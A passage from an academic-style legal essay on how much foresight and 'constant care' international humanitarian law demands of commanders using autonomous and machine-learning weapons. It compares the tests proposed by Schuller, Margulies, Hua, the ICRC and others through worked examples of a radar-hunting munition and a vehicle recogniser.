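Criminal law has a more definite standard. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a person knows of a consequence if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events" (Hua 2020, *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*). Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, distinguishes a person who activates a weapon knowing that a war crime is virtually certain from one who knows only that one could result. The second person is reckless. Recklessness is sometimes enough under customary law, but the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

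Whether a commander knows that a weapon will hit civilians may depend on how many civilians the weapon encounters. If it misidentifies 1 civilian vehicle in 100, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is just under 10% after 10 civilian vehicles and 95% after 300. A commander who expects it to encounter 300 is much closer to knowing that an error will happen than one who expects 10, although a prosecutor would still have to prove the other elements of the crime.

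This standard is a poor guide to how much foresight IHL requires because it gives commanders a reason not to learn about a weapon. The less they find out, the harder it is to prove what they knew. Some experts in the SIPRI study also oppose importing criminal law's mental elements into IHL, arguing that a commander's mistake is not necessarily a violation, let alone a war crime. Others think comparing the two standards would help users see how much control they need.

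### A fresh judgement or a good record

Legal scholars have proposed several tests for how much a commander must foresee. The strictest that Hua discusses comes from a 2016 briefing paper by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes for the CCW talks. Military theorists separate the strategic level, where a state sets its aims, from the operational level, where commanders plan campaigns, and the tactical level, where forces fight individual engagements. Roff and Moyes want people to make legal judgements at the tactical level too, so that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. If people judge only at the higher levels, they know less and less about where and when each strike will happen, until they can hardly predict the outcome.

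Under this test, the commander only has to forecast over a short period, which makes the forecasts more accurate. Its weakness is that it depends on what counts as an attack. If a two-hour search with 20 strikes is one attack, the test requires little more than a decision to launch. If every strike is an attack, someone would have to approve each burst from a ship's gun, even when it is defending against several missiles at once. Hua objects that requiring approval assumes people judge better than the machine, which may not be true when they have too much data to process in the time available.

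Alan Schuller's 2017 test is whether it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with IHL. If it is, nobody needs to approve individual strikes, because people can control the weapon through its programming and physical limits such as a small warhead. Only legally relevant behaviour has to be predictable, so a drone may take a route its operators did not expect, as long as its choice of targets is predictable. Schuller chose "reasonably" because certainty is impossible on a battlefield, and a lower standard would encourage operators to blame the computer for violations.

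Hua supports the test but finds that it gives engineers little practical guidance and doesn't account for the people who operate the weapon. An operator may trust a learned system too much, or overrule a correct choice because it looks strange. Hua therefore recommends testing weapons with many different operators and in many different places. More fundamentally, Schuller's test depends on what compliance means, which is itself disputed. Two lawyers who disagree on whether three deaths are excessive in an attack on a spare radar will also disagree on whether a weapon that predictably carries out such attacks complies with the law. The test also doesn't specify how often the weapon may be wrong.

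Peter Margulies takes a middle course he calls "dynamic diligence". The weapon must be able to trigger human review in riskier settings, such as a city with civilians. People must be able to override it at any time, but they don't have to intervene if it performs at least as well as they would. In his view, whether human involvement protects civilians or puts them at greater risk is an empirical question.

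Hua objects that an override can do harm. In a hypothetical case, a weapon plans to strike a target where ten civilians will die, and a supervisor switches to another target that seems more obviously lawful. (Hua writes that the second strike kills fewer than ten, presumably a slip, since the example shows added harm only if it kills more.) The example works only because the supervisor chooses a new target. If the override can only cancel a strike, the supervisor cannot add to the deaths the weapon causes, although cancelling may do harm in other ways, such as leaving an enemy launcher free to fire.

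Unexpected errors are a more serious problem for Margulies's approach. The weapon's software triggers a request for human review only if it classifies the situation as risky. A model that identifies a school bus as a troop carrier with 99% confidence would probably not trigger one. A supervisor would then have to notice the mistake to override the weapon, and Heller cites studies in which people trusted automated systems too much, regardless of their expertise and even after being warned to check the results.

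### Can a weapon aim for the best outcome?

Under Hua's own test, reasonable predictability is the minimum, and there is a further duty: where feasible, the weapon should maximise the probability of complying with IHL. Hua calls this "optimal predictability" and derives it from existing duties, such as choosing the means of attack that endangers civilians least. How much the duty requires depends on what is feasible. A soldier under fire cannot compare 20 ways of attacking a target, but software might do so with little extra effort. The same legal duty could therefore require more of an army that uses such software.

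Hua suggests programming the weapon with utility theory. Designers give each possible outcome a value, called its utility, and the software multiplies this by the probability of the outcome. For an option a with possible outcomes o, the expected utility is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The weapon selects the option with the highest total. The probabilities can come from data and models, but someone has to supply the utilities. Hua quotes Schuller's point that a rational decision of this kind depends on "the relative importance of various goals". In an attack, the goals include saving civilians and destroying the target. Nobody has managed to write down their relative importance for the proportionality rule.

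If designers try to avoid the problem by including only civilian harm, the weapon can minimise civilian deaths by never firing. A weapon that maximises its chance of complying with IHL would also rarely fire, since the law generally doesn't oblige anyone to attack.

The two objectives can also lead to different targets. Suppose the weapon must strike either a command vehicle or a less valuable supply truck. The command vehicle is 99% certain to be military, and striking it will kill three bystanders, which would not be excessive given the vehicle's importance. The truck is 97% certain to be military and has no bystanders, but if it is civilian, the strike will kill its two occupants. The expected number of civilian deaths is 0.06 for the truck and at least 3 for the command vehicle. A weapon that minimises harm selects the truck, while one that maximises the probability of a lawful strike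 selects the command vehicle. Hua describes the objective both ways without choosing between them.

In a more promising version, the commander chooses the target and the weapon finds the least harmful way to attack it. Suppose the target is an important radar, and the commander requires at least a 90% chance of destroying it.

| Option | Chance of destroying the radar | Expected civilian deaths |
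|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 95% | 1 |
| Wait 30 seconds | 91% | 0.1 |
| Wait 5 minutes | 70% | 0 |

The weapon waits 30 seconds, which seems sensible. It would have struck at once if the commander had required a 95% chance, and waited five minutes if the commander had required 70%. Whoever sets this requirement decides how much military advantage to give up to protect civilians, even if nobody has explicitly assigned a value to a life. Someone must also decide that the remaining 0.1 expected deaths are not excessive.

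Once a person has made the proportionality judgement, designers can specify the part of Hua's objective about choosing less harmful means. They cannot specify the rest without solving the problem that the proportionality rule raises. Hua's main evidence that machines might one day manage the rest is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and became better than any human. The program could score its own games because the rules of Go determine who has won, but no such rule exists for scoring a simulated air strike in which five people die.

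### Does anyone have to be able to explain it?

The ICRC would ban weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It considers such weapons potentially indiscriminate by nature, because using one amounts to firing without knowing what it will hit. It also holds that commanders can assess every possible strike in advance only if strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small. A weapon that behaves in ways nobody has thought of produces outcomes the commander has not assessed.

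Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues reply in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that predictability is a spectrum, and that no army would want a weapon at the unpredictable end of it. They also say that a very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under certain conditions if it could do almost no damage. The word "sufficiently" in the proposed ban allows for differences of degree, but someone still has to decide how much predictability is sufficient.

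The wording is also ambiguous. In 2021 the ICRC wanted to prohibit weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "and" explain. The executive summary of its recent position paper uses "or" instead. The ICRC probably still means that a weapon must meet all three conditions. But a state that wanted a narrower ban could read the newer wording as covering only weapons that fail all three, which would allow a weapon with a well-tested error rate even if nobody could explain its errors.

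In his 2026 post for the Lieber Institute, William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, similarly asks whether good test results are enough to justify using a system if nobody knows how it turns data into answers. The system may have given the right answers in testing for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning may later produce disastrous answers. The network that recognised vehicles partly from the ground around them is a real example.

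Boothby leaves open whether an unexplained process can count as discriminating. The text of Article 51(4) suggests that it can, because the test is whether people can direct the weapon and limit its effects, and a good record in realistic trials is evidence that they can. But an explanation shows where that record stops being relevant. Engineers who know that a recogniser relies on the shape of a gun barrel can work out what will happen in snow. If they know only that it was right 97% of the time on grass, they have to test it again in snow and in every other condition the army expects.

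Boothby also argues that testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system go wrong, and must test for all of them. For a learned system, nobody could be sure that such a list was complete. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out most of the weapons he discusses, and he doubts that states would accept that. A state fighting for survival will pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set a required level for each use, perhaps ten out of ten for a decision to use nuclear weapons.

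### Who sets the threshold?

Boothby would have each state set the required level of predictability in national policy. Weapon reviewers would then apply it, and commanders could assume that the systems issued to them were lawful within the stated limits. Commanders would not have to judge a neural network during a war. However, two allies could use the same weapon on the same road under different thresholds, and each state would decide how much risk to impose on another country's civilians.

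Blanchard and colleagues propose a common method, a risk grid. They rate the severity of a possible harm on five levels, from minimal to major, and its likelihood in five equal bands from 0 to 1. The grid combines the two ratings into a risk that is negligible, low, high or extreme. They offer it as a starting point and acknowledge that such grids have well-known faults.

The likelihood bands are so wide that very different risks can get the same rating, which is a serious fault here. A major harm with a likelihood of up to 20% counts as a low risk, so a weapon that misidentifies 1 civilian vehicle in 100 gets the same rating as one that misidentifies 19 in 100. The rating also depends on whether the likelihood is calculated per vehicle or per mission. If the weapon has a 1% chance of misidentifying any one civilian vehicle, the likelihood per vehicle is in the lowest band. Over a mission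 in which it will assess 300 civilian vehicles, the likelihood of at least one error is 95%, which is in the highest band. If killing a family counts as a major harm, the same weapon's risk is low per vehicle and extreme per mission.

The proposal's treatment of weak evidence is more useful. If an estimated error rate rests on little data or doubtful assumptions, Blanchard and colleagues would treat it like a well-supported estimate one band higher. In their grid, that single step can raise the rating of a serious harm from negligible to high. So an army that had tested its recogniser only on sandstone and bare soil could not claim the full benefit of a 97% score.

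They also consider how much risk people should accept in return for the weapon's benefits, and adapt a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × A) / (C × B)

Here I is how far the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, C is the importance of what the weapon would achieve, and A and B are the general weights of the two interests. A high result favours protecting the principle. Suppose A and B are equal and I is 4. If one government sets C at 2, the result is 2. If another sets C at 16 for the same weapon, the result is 0.25. Like the formula for proportionality, this one shows where the disagreement lies but cannot settle it. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign numbers.

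They would leave the choice to a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations, but they admit it is hard to say who belongs to the "community" when the weapons cross borders. The people most at risk live where the next war will happen. Nobody knows yet who they are, and they are unlikely to have much influence over the attacking army.

### A recogniser that errs less often than soldiers

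The tests lead to different conclusions about a weapon that is better than people on average but makes mistakes nobody can anticipate. Suppose an army wants to stop enemy trucks on a country road at night. In trials with 10,000 civilian vehicles, soldiers watching thermal video wrongly identified 300 as military. A learned recogniser wrongly identified 100 and detected as many real military trucks as the soldiers did. Most of the soldiers' mistakes had familiar causes, such as tiredness and distance. The recogniser's mistakes included a horsebox at close range and a milk tanker in clear weather, and the engineers could find no pattern in its mistakes.

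| Test | Does it allow the recogniser to select targets? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Only within an attack that a person has judged | What counts as one attack |
| Schuller | Probably | Whether the 1% error rate holds on this road |
| Margulies | Yes, if people can review and override its choices | Whether the radio link works and someone is watching |
| Hua | Yes, unless a feasible alternative does better | What else the army could use |
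| ICRC | No | Civilians use the road, and nobody can explain the errors |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Undecided | The threshold, and who sets it |

Schuller and Hua allow the recogniser because they accept a reliable error rate as sufficient foresight. The ICRC considers an error rate insufficient because the commander must be able to assess each possible strike, including one on the milk tanker.

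Hua's test could still lead to human review. If soldiers checked every vehicle that the recogniser flagged, and their mistakes were unrelated to the recogniser's, both would be wrong about only 3 civilian vehicles in 10,000. The strangeness of the machine's errors would then help, since even a tired soldier can recognise a milk tanker. But if the soldiers came to trust the recogniser and accepted nine out of ten of its mistakes, the error rate would fall only from 1% to 0.9%.

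### Are soldiers any more predictable?

A commander who sends out a platoon cannot predict which soldier will misjudge which car, but nobody calls the platoon an indiscriminate weapon. Heller argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who perceives accurately and reasons calmly, whereas real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased. Heller cites a 1993 study of naval air-defence officers, whose conclusions depended heavily on the order in which they received evidence. They also remembered more of the evidence that supported their conclusions, and experienced officers were as biased as trainees. According to one estimate Heller quotes, misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq.

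Heller would therefore replace real-time human control with "meaningful human certification", a term from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Before the battle, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. They would have the advantage of time to think without being shot at, but they would also have fewer facts. Someone who certifies a weapon in the morning cannot know that a convoy of refugees will take the road at night, while even a frightened soldier at the roadside may recognise the convoy.

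The comparison with soldiers also overlooks that a commander does not have to foresee every situation a platoon will meet, because soldiers have legal duties of their own and can judge each situation when they meet it. A weapon has no such duties and makes no such judgement, so its commander has to foresee more, even if the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

An attack can also be unlawful even if the recogniser is more accurate than soldiers. Suppose that only 2 in 100 vehicles are military, as on the road out of the besieged town, and that the recogniser and the soldiers each find 95% of those. About 34% of the vehicles that the recogniser flags will be civilian, compared with 61% for the soldiers. The recogniser is clearly better, but about a third of the vehicles it would destroy are civilian, so the commander should not rely on either the recogniser or the soldiers to decide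 when to fire. The comparison matters more if the attack is otherwise lawful, because the duty to choose the least harmful feasible means then favours the recogniser.

### The same mistake in every copy

One reply to Heller is that soldiers make different mistakes, while every copy of a model makes the same one. Blanchard and colleagues also note that a malfunction can set off a chain reaction of unintended attacks. But copies can fail together even if each is working normally and none affects the others.

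Suppose the recogniser's 100 mistakes did have a common cause, which the engineers missed. A certain replacement exhaust filter changes a vehicle's heat pattern, and about 1 civilian vehicle in 100 has one. The horsebox and the milk tanker both had one. Then an aid agency fits the filter to all 40 of its trucks and sends them down the road in a convoy. The munitions monitoring the road all use the same model, and they identify all 40 trucks as military. Soldiers with a 3% error rate would misidentify about one of the 40. If their errors were independent, they would have less than a 1% chance of misidentifying five or more.

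An average error rate does not show this difference. Over 10,000 vehicles with the usual mix of filters, the recogniser would still make a third as many mistakes as the soldiers. But a commander who knows only the average cannot tell whether to expect a mistake every few days or the loss of a whole convoy in one night, and the proportionality judgement may differ between the two.

Soldiers' errors are not fully independent either, because soldiers share training, orders and rumours. A false report over the radio can mislead a whole company, as one battery's mistake misled the command centre near Karbala. Once someone has found a machine's fault, engineers can correct every copy with one update, while an army has to retrain its soldiers in groups. Boothby doubts that people will always find the fault in time. They can usually work out why a soldier made a mistake and learn from it, but they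 may not discover what went wrong with an AI system until much later, or at all. Until they do, an army that keeps using the recogniser risks repeating the mistake wherever it has sent a copy.

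## What does the duty of constant care require once a weapon acts on its own?

A commander's legal duties go beyond forecasting what a weapon will do. Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects whenever they conduct military operations, and this duty continues after a weapon is launched. If an army discovers a fault in its target recogniser while munitions carrying it are in the air, it is too late for a better forecast to help, but someone may still be able to call the munitions back. No treaty defines "constant care", and lawyers disagree about how much it demands when nobody is watching the weapon.

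### What the words cover

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol takes "military operations" to mean "any movements, manoeuvres and other activities whatsoever" that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. The term is much broader than "attack", which Article 49 defines as an act of violence against the adversary. A munition that circles for an hour without finding a radar is not obviously attacking, but its flight is a military operation. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) cites the lawyers Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who apply the duty even to unarmed machines. In their view, an army's self-driving vehicle should avoid injuring civilians, and its drones should not crash into civilian buildings when they lose contact with their operators.

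Article 57(4) is more loosely worded and requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. Quéguiner, in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, distinguishes it from the rules that protect civilians on land. Article 57(4) covers the ship's gun firing over open water. The radar-hunting munition also flies, but it endangers people on the ground, so its commander owes them the full duty.

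The fullest explanation of "constant" comes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of legal experts restated international law for cyber operations. According to their commentary on Rule 114, nobody involved in planning or carrying out an operation may at any time ignore its effects on civilians, and this requires "situational awareness at all times". The manual is not a treaty, and Hua finds it too vague to show whether a learning weapon needs any human control. Still, situational awareness is a fairly concrete requirement, and a two-hour flight that nobody monitors is hard to reconcile with it.

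Asaf Lubin, in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, argues that the duty has no time limits and applies even in peacetime, for example when an army collects data to prepare for combat. He describes "target banks", where armies store information about possible targets. A building listed as a weapons store may later become a kindergarten, so the army has to keep checking its records. The example is convincing, but the general claim is harder to reconcile with the words "in the conduct of military operations". Lubin himself would ask in each case how closely the activity relates to combat.

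Whether a commander has met the duty of constant care depends on what reasonable steps they took to protect civilians, not on whether civilians died. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the ICTY called the obligation to do everything feasible "high but not absolute" in its *Final Report to the Prosecutor*, and left commanders some discretion over which resources to use. Hua quotes this as guidance on constant care, although the committee was discussing the narrower duty to verify targets. Lubin adds that the duty of constant care sometimes requires commanders to accept more risk to their own forces.

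### Armies outside the Protocol

The United States has not ratified the Protocol, so the duty can bind it only as customary law. In *Kupreškić* (2000), the ICTY considered Articles 57 and 58 as a whole and found that no state appeared to contest them, including states that had not ratified. Lubin considers the duty's customary status settled, but also quotes Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote *Out of the Loop* and thinks it is an open question whether Article 57(1) restates customary law.

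American officials tend to describe the duty in different terms. In a 2019 speech quoted by Jensen, Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke of an obligation to take "feasible precautions for the protection of the civilian population". He called human control a useful means of meeting such obligations, but not an end in itself. According to *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, a non-binding political declaration on military AI developed by the United States requires commanders to "exercise appropriate care".

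The difference between appropriate and constant care could matter during a long search. Jensen regards the specific precautions in Article 57(2) as customary law binding on every state, but they concern attacks. If a munition's search does not yet count as an attack, and the wider duty of constant care does not bind the United States, it is unclear what care an American commander legally owes to people who walk into the search area.

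### Verify, choose, cancel

The precautions in Article 57(2) apply constant care to attacks. The first is to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The commander of the radar-hunting munition has no particular target to verify at launch, and so has to verify the assumptions behind the launch. This means checking whether there are enemy radars in the area, whether anything civilian emits a matching signal, and how old the intelligence is. The NATO committee thought that the duty to verify requires commanders to set up an effective system for gathering intelligence.

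The attacker must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. The ICTY committee accepted that commanders may consider their stocks of each weapon, likely future needs, the timing of the attack and the risks to their own forces. Suppose an army has 40 munitions that cannot be recalled and 5 that can. It need not use the 5 over an empty plain, and because it has so few, it has a strong reason to save them for places with a road and a town.

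Dorsey (2025) stresses in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that attackers must exhaust their duties of constant care and precaution before and during the proportionality assessment. She writes about software that supports people's targeting decisions, but the order matters for autonomous weapons too. Before a commander asks whether destroying a radar is worth two civilian lives, the staff should find out whether having the weapon search for less time or at a different hour would keep those two people out of danger.

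Finally, the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful. Some attacks cannot be stopped once they begin, and Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who point out that this has always been true of projectiles. But he writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence they receive from outside or gather themselves.

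That standard is hard for simple weapons to meet. A munition that detects only radio signals gathers no evidence about refugees, and if it has no radio link, nobody can send it any. The Harpy can break off a dive when it loses the radar signal, but that does not meet the standard either, because cancellation has to depend on the facts that would make the attack unlawful.

### To whom must it become apparent?

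The duties to verify and to choose the least harmful means fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but the cancellation rule does not specify who must cancel. In a crewed aircraft, the pilot is the obvious person to do it. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft attacked a convoy of refugees near Djakovica in Kosovo, killing 70 to 75 civilians and injuring 100 or more. The ICTY committee found that the attack stopped as soon as the aircrews became aware that civilians were present. The aircrews learned this far too late, but they were able to stop the attack themselves.

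While an autonomous munition is searching, an operator, the commander or a soldier in another unit might notice civilians, or only the munition's software might detect them. Software cannot owe a legal duty, but people can set the weapon to hold its fire when it detects civilians. Before launch, they then have to choose the confidence level at which the software treats people as present. That choice determines when the presence of civilians will count as apparent. If they require 80% confidence and the software reaches 60% over a group of refugees, the munition will not hold its fire.

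In *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare* (2017), a study group of the International Law Association bases the assessment of proportionality on what the attacker knew, or should have known from information available from all sources, at the time of the attack. If a surveillance drone from another unit films refugees entering the search area and nobody tells the commander, the commander arguably should have known, because the army already had the footage and could have arranged to pass it on.

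The word "apparent" seems to cover only facts that somebody has actually noticed. If it also covered everything that people could have noticed by looking, the cancellation rule would contain an almost unlimited duty to look. It makes more sense to read the two rules together. Constant care obliges the army to arrange, as far as is feasible, for important news to reach someone who can act on it. The cancellation rule applies once the news arrives. If nobody was looking, any breach lies in the arrangements, and the army cannot excuse itself by saying that nothing became apparent.

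### When does one attack end and the next begin?

The definition in Article 49 does not settle how many attacks a munition makes in two hours, or when they start. At least four readings are possible, and they differ on when the commander's duties apply.

| Reading | When must someone verify targets and weigh harm? | What applies during the search? |
|---|---|---|
| The launch is the attack | Once, at launch | Constant care, but there is no attack left to cancel |
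| The whole flight is one attack | At launch, for the whole flight | Constant care and the duty to cancel |
| Each strike is an attack, starting when the munition selects a target | At each strike | Constant care only |
| Each strike is an attack, starting at activation (the ICRC's view) | At launch, for every possible strike | Constant care and the duty to cancel |

The first reading suits an artillery shell. During a one-minute flight, someone walking at 4 km/h covers about 67 metres, so the gunners' picture of who is near the target will still be roughly right when the shell lands. In two hours, the same person can walk 8 km, most of the way across the munition's search area. The first reading doesn't account for such changes between launch and strike.

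The second reading works for a single munition that can strike once, but less well for a swarm that patrols a border for a month, because one judgement on the first morning would cover strikes four weeks later. The third reading keeps each judgement close to the strike, but the duties to verify and weigh would arise when there may be nobody available to perform them.

The ICRC's reading avoids both problems, but it requires the commander to judge many strikes that will never happen. The Geneva Academy reaches a similar position through a different argument. It wants people to exercise active control over every individual attack, either continuously or at frequent intervals, and to limit each attack in space and time so that they can recognise changes and respond. The length of the interval matters because, if someone checks the area every 30 minutes, refugees who arrive at minute 70 can go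 unnoticed until minute 90.

For parties to the Protocol, the choice among the four readings matters less, because the search is a military operation under all of them and the duty of constant care therefore applies. For a state that accepts only the precautions in attack, whether anyone has to keep watching may depend on the reading.

### Does autonomy break the link?

David Akerson argued in 2013 that autonomy itself infringes the duty of constant care. As Hua quotes him, replacing human input with robotic autonomy "represents a break" between the force that owes the duty and its ability to exercise it. The machine has no obligations and cannot take over the duty, so the armed force still owes care to civilians after giving up the means of providing it.

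As a general argument this is too broad, because it would also apply to gunners, who lose control of a shell when they fire it. It also requires care to come from a person close to the strike. Jensen uses a scenario by Merel Ekelhof to show that modern forces already work differently. In it, an F-16 pilot drops a bomb in bad weather on a target he or she cannot see, relying on the aircraft's computer, the bomb's guidance system and the staff who checked the target. The pilot has verified very little, but the force as a whole may have taken great care.

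If refugees appear, headquarters can radio that pilot until the moment the bomb is released, but it can't reach a fire-and-forget munition after launch. Akerson's argument is much stronger when a weapon spends hours beyond anyone's reach in a place where civilians may move, because the break lasts long enough for the facts to change and the force chose to create it. His chapter is titled *The Illegality of Offensive Lethal Autonomy*, so it may not be about defensive weapons such as the ship's gun.

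Hua replies that it is "far from clear" whether IHL requires a minimum level of human control over weapons that learn. Article 57 aims to spare civilians, so supervision should always be judged by whether it reduces harm to them. Hua argues that constant care could even require people not to intervene where intervention would make things worse.

Hua is right that the text does not mention an operator or a radio link. But the law can still require a minimum level of care without requiring a minimum level of human control, and only people can owe that care. Hua's second point also comes close to judging care by its results. A commander who launches an untested weapon that happens to harm no one was lucky rather than careful. The reply therefore works only if the commander has good grounds, before launch, to believe that the weapon does better alone. Leaving it alone could then be the careful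 choice.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* similarly holds that the issue is when commanders must take greater care, not the technology itself. On that approach, a long flight without a link is a reason to require more care beforehand, and sometimes not to launch.

### Care taken before release

In Jensen's account, most of the care is taken before launch. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not specify that a human must carry it out, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. In the meantime, the duty falls on everyone who plans or decides, a phrase he reads broadly to include commanders at every level and the people who develop, review and approve the weapon. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and several other states complained that the phrase was unclear, and the Swiss feared that it would burden junior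 officers. According to the ICRC's commentary, a very large majority still wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat.

Spreading the duty this widely answers the complaint that nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but it also means that everyone can do their part properly while nobody is assigned to watch the road after launch. An article on Rethinking SLIC says people can control such a weapon at three points: during development and testing, at activation, and during operation, usually by cancelling an attack. Jensen explains the first two well. For the third, he relies on the weapon's ability to cancel an attack, and he sees nothing inherent in autonomous weapons that would prevent it. That may be true in general, but it does not help an army whose munition has neither a camera nor a radio link.

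Jensen also writes that operators must ensure that an autonomous system "can exercise constant care". This is better understood as shorthand, since taken literally it would transfer the duty to the machine. The system can hold its fire under certain conditions, and people take care by choosing those conditions and finding out whether they work.

### Two hours with the simple munition

The radar-hunting munition shows what the duty of constant care might involve. As before, it searches an area 10 km by 10 km for two hours and can strike once. At minute 70, about 600 refugees on foot enter the area along the main road from the east. They come from a town 8 km outside the area and walk at 4 km/h. The simple version of the munition responds only to radar signals.

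At the design stage, engineers can narrow the frequency band and make the munition destroy itself if it finds no radar. They also decide whether to fit a radio link, which will matter most at minute 70. Lawyers can argue over whether constant care applies this early, but Article 36 of the Protocol separately requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

Most of the work of taking constant care is done during planning. The staff need to know where the radars are likely to be, who lives or works nearby, and what might make people move. They also have to study a larger area than the munition will search. A person can walk 8 km during a two-hour search, so anyone within that distance of the search area's edge at launch could be inside it before the search ends.

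The refugees left their town 50 minutes before launch. At launch, they are on the road about 4.7 km outside the search area, where a surveillance drone could film them. A commander who looked only inside the search area would miss them. Even without a drone, the commander could have expected refugees if the town had come under fire that morning.

For people in cars travelling at 40 km/h, the margin around the area would be 80 km, which is far too much to watch. Cutting the search to 30 minutes reduces the margin to 2 km for walkers and 20 km for cars. These refugees would then arrive 40 minutes after the search ended.

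At release, the commander checks that the information is still current, sets the time limit and decides whether to go ahead. Suppose the army has dropped leaflets telling people to stay off the road. The refugees may still use it because they have nowhere else to go. *Challenges of 21st Century Warfare* makes clear that even an effective warning does not relieve the attacker of the other precautions, including those owed to people who ignored it.

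**Flight.** If the munition has a link and somebody is watching the road, the commander learns about the refugees soon after minute 70. The mission need not end, because the column is about a kilometre long and a radar on the far side of the area may be nowhere near it. The commander could confine the rest of the search to the western half, or suspend it. Carrying on exactly as before would be hard to defend.

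If there is no link, nobody can do anything for the remaining 50 minutes. The munition will dive on a radar beside the refugees just as it would on one in an empty field. The cancellation rule cannot require the impossible, so any breach must have happened earlier. The commander may have failed to look beyond the edge of the area, or chosen two hours when 30 minutes would have been enough. Using this munition near a road that refugees were likely to take may also have been careless if the army had a munition it could recall.

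After an attack, the army should find out what the munition hit and who was nearby. Once it learns that refugees use the road, it cannot plausibly claim to be surprised by them next time. Laura Dickinson, whom Jensen cites, recommends administrative inquiries that can lead to sanctions or wider reforms. These inquiries can deal with incidents in which nobody had the intent that most crimes require.

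### Two hours with the adaptive munition

The adaptive version also carries a camera and learned software that holds fire when it detects people close to the radar. At minute 70 the refugees enter the area as before.

**Design.** Much more of the care now goes into data and testing, perhaps years before the flight. Lubin wants armies to build constant care into the design of military AI through continuous weapons reviews and human rights impact assessments. In *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, Bruun and Bo (2025) say the duty arguably requires armies to consider the diversity of the whole civilian population, including differences in age, gender, ethnicity and disability. For example, software may fail to detect people in wheelchairs if the training data includes few of them. Refugees may also look unlike the pedestrians in most training images if children are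 lying under blankets on a cart or adults are bent under mattresses.

More representative data can reduce this risk, but Bruun and Bo point out that collecting it means gathering more information about local people. An army might have to increase its surveillance of civilians to protect them.

Engineers must also decide what happens after the munition holds its fire. Suppose a radar stands beside the road, and the column takes about 15 minutes to pass it. The munition flies over every three minutes, making five passes, and the software detects the people 90% of the time. If its errors on different passes are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

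1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

One miss is enough for the munition to strike. The errors are probably not independent, since the scene changes little between passes, so the chance of at least one miss should be between 10% and 41%. Engineers could avoid the extra risk by programming the munition to rule out a radar for the rest of the flight once it detects people there. A commander who reads only "90%" in a test report cannot tell whether the munition has this safeguard.

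**Planning.** Staff still have to find out where civilians may be, but they also have to ask whether the software will recognise them there. For example, they need to know whether this version has been tested on crowds with carts, in the light and from the height planned for the operation. Few commanders could judge the answers alone. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* calls for planners of complex cyber operations to have technical experts available where feasible, and Hua thinks the same obviously applies to autonomous weapons.

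Bruun and Bo would rely on the software much less. They argue that because users may be unable to check an autonomous weapon's outputs after activation, they must exercise control in advance by using it only where the risk of harmful bias is low. Their example is an attack on clearly identifiable military objects in an area without civilians. On that view, the camera is a useful safeguard if refugees appear unexpectedly, but the commander cannot use it to justify searching an area where people are likely to be on the road.

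Before release, someone has to check the surroundings and confirm that the munition has the software version the engineers tested and the settings the commander approved.

If there is a link to the munition during flight, the operator now has to watch both the road and the munition. If the surveillance drone shows hundreds of refugees but the munition flies over them and reports no people, its recogniser is failing, and the commander has good reason to call the munition back even if it has not found a radar. The simple version could never give this warning because it does not look for people.

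Without a link, the adaptive munition still has some chance of sparing the refugees, but that chance depends on tests completed long before anyone knew the refugees were there. If the software detects such people only 40% of the time, the munition would strike a radar beside them on the first pass in 60% of cases, rather than the 10% expected from the test report.

Afterwards, the army has to examine flights that went well, too. If the munition failed to detect the refugees but found no radar, nobody was hurt, and there may be no complaint to investigate. Its records would still contain evidence of a flaw that may also be in every other copy of the software. To find the flaw, someone has to compare what the munition reported with what was really on the road, then tell the engineers and the commanders who have the same version.

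Much of the care thus falls to people the commander may never meet. For example, a tester may have noted two years earlier that the software often misses people on carts, while the commander received a one-page summary giving only its average performance. The International Law Association's test includes information "available from all sources", which should surely include an armed force's own test reports. The commander may have acted reasonably on the summary, but the armed force would find it hard to argue that it could not have known about the problem.

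## Can a weapon adapt within limits that a commander can foresee?

A commander who has seen only a one-page summary of a weapon's tests could still use it with some assurance if its mistakes could do only limited harm. The main proposed solution to the dilemma relies on this idea. A learned model interprets the scene, and short hand-written programs restrict what the weapon can do, whatever the model's output. The commander then has to foresee what the restrictions allow, but not how the model will classify every vehicle.

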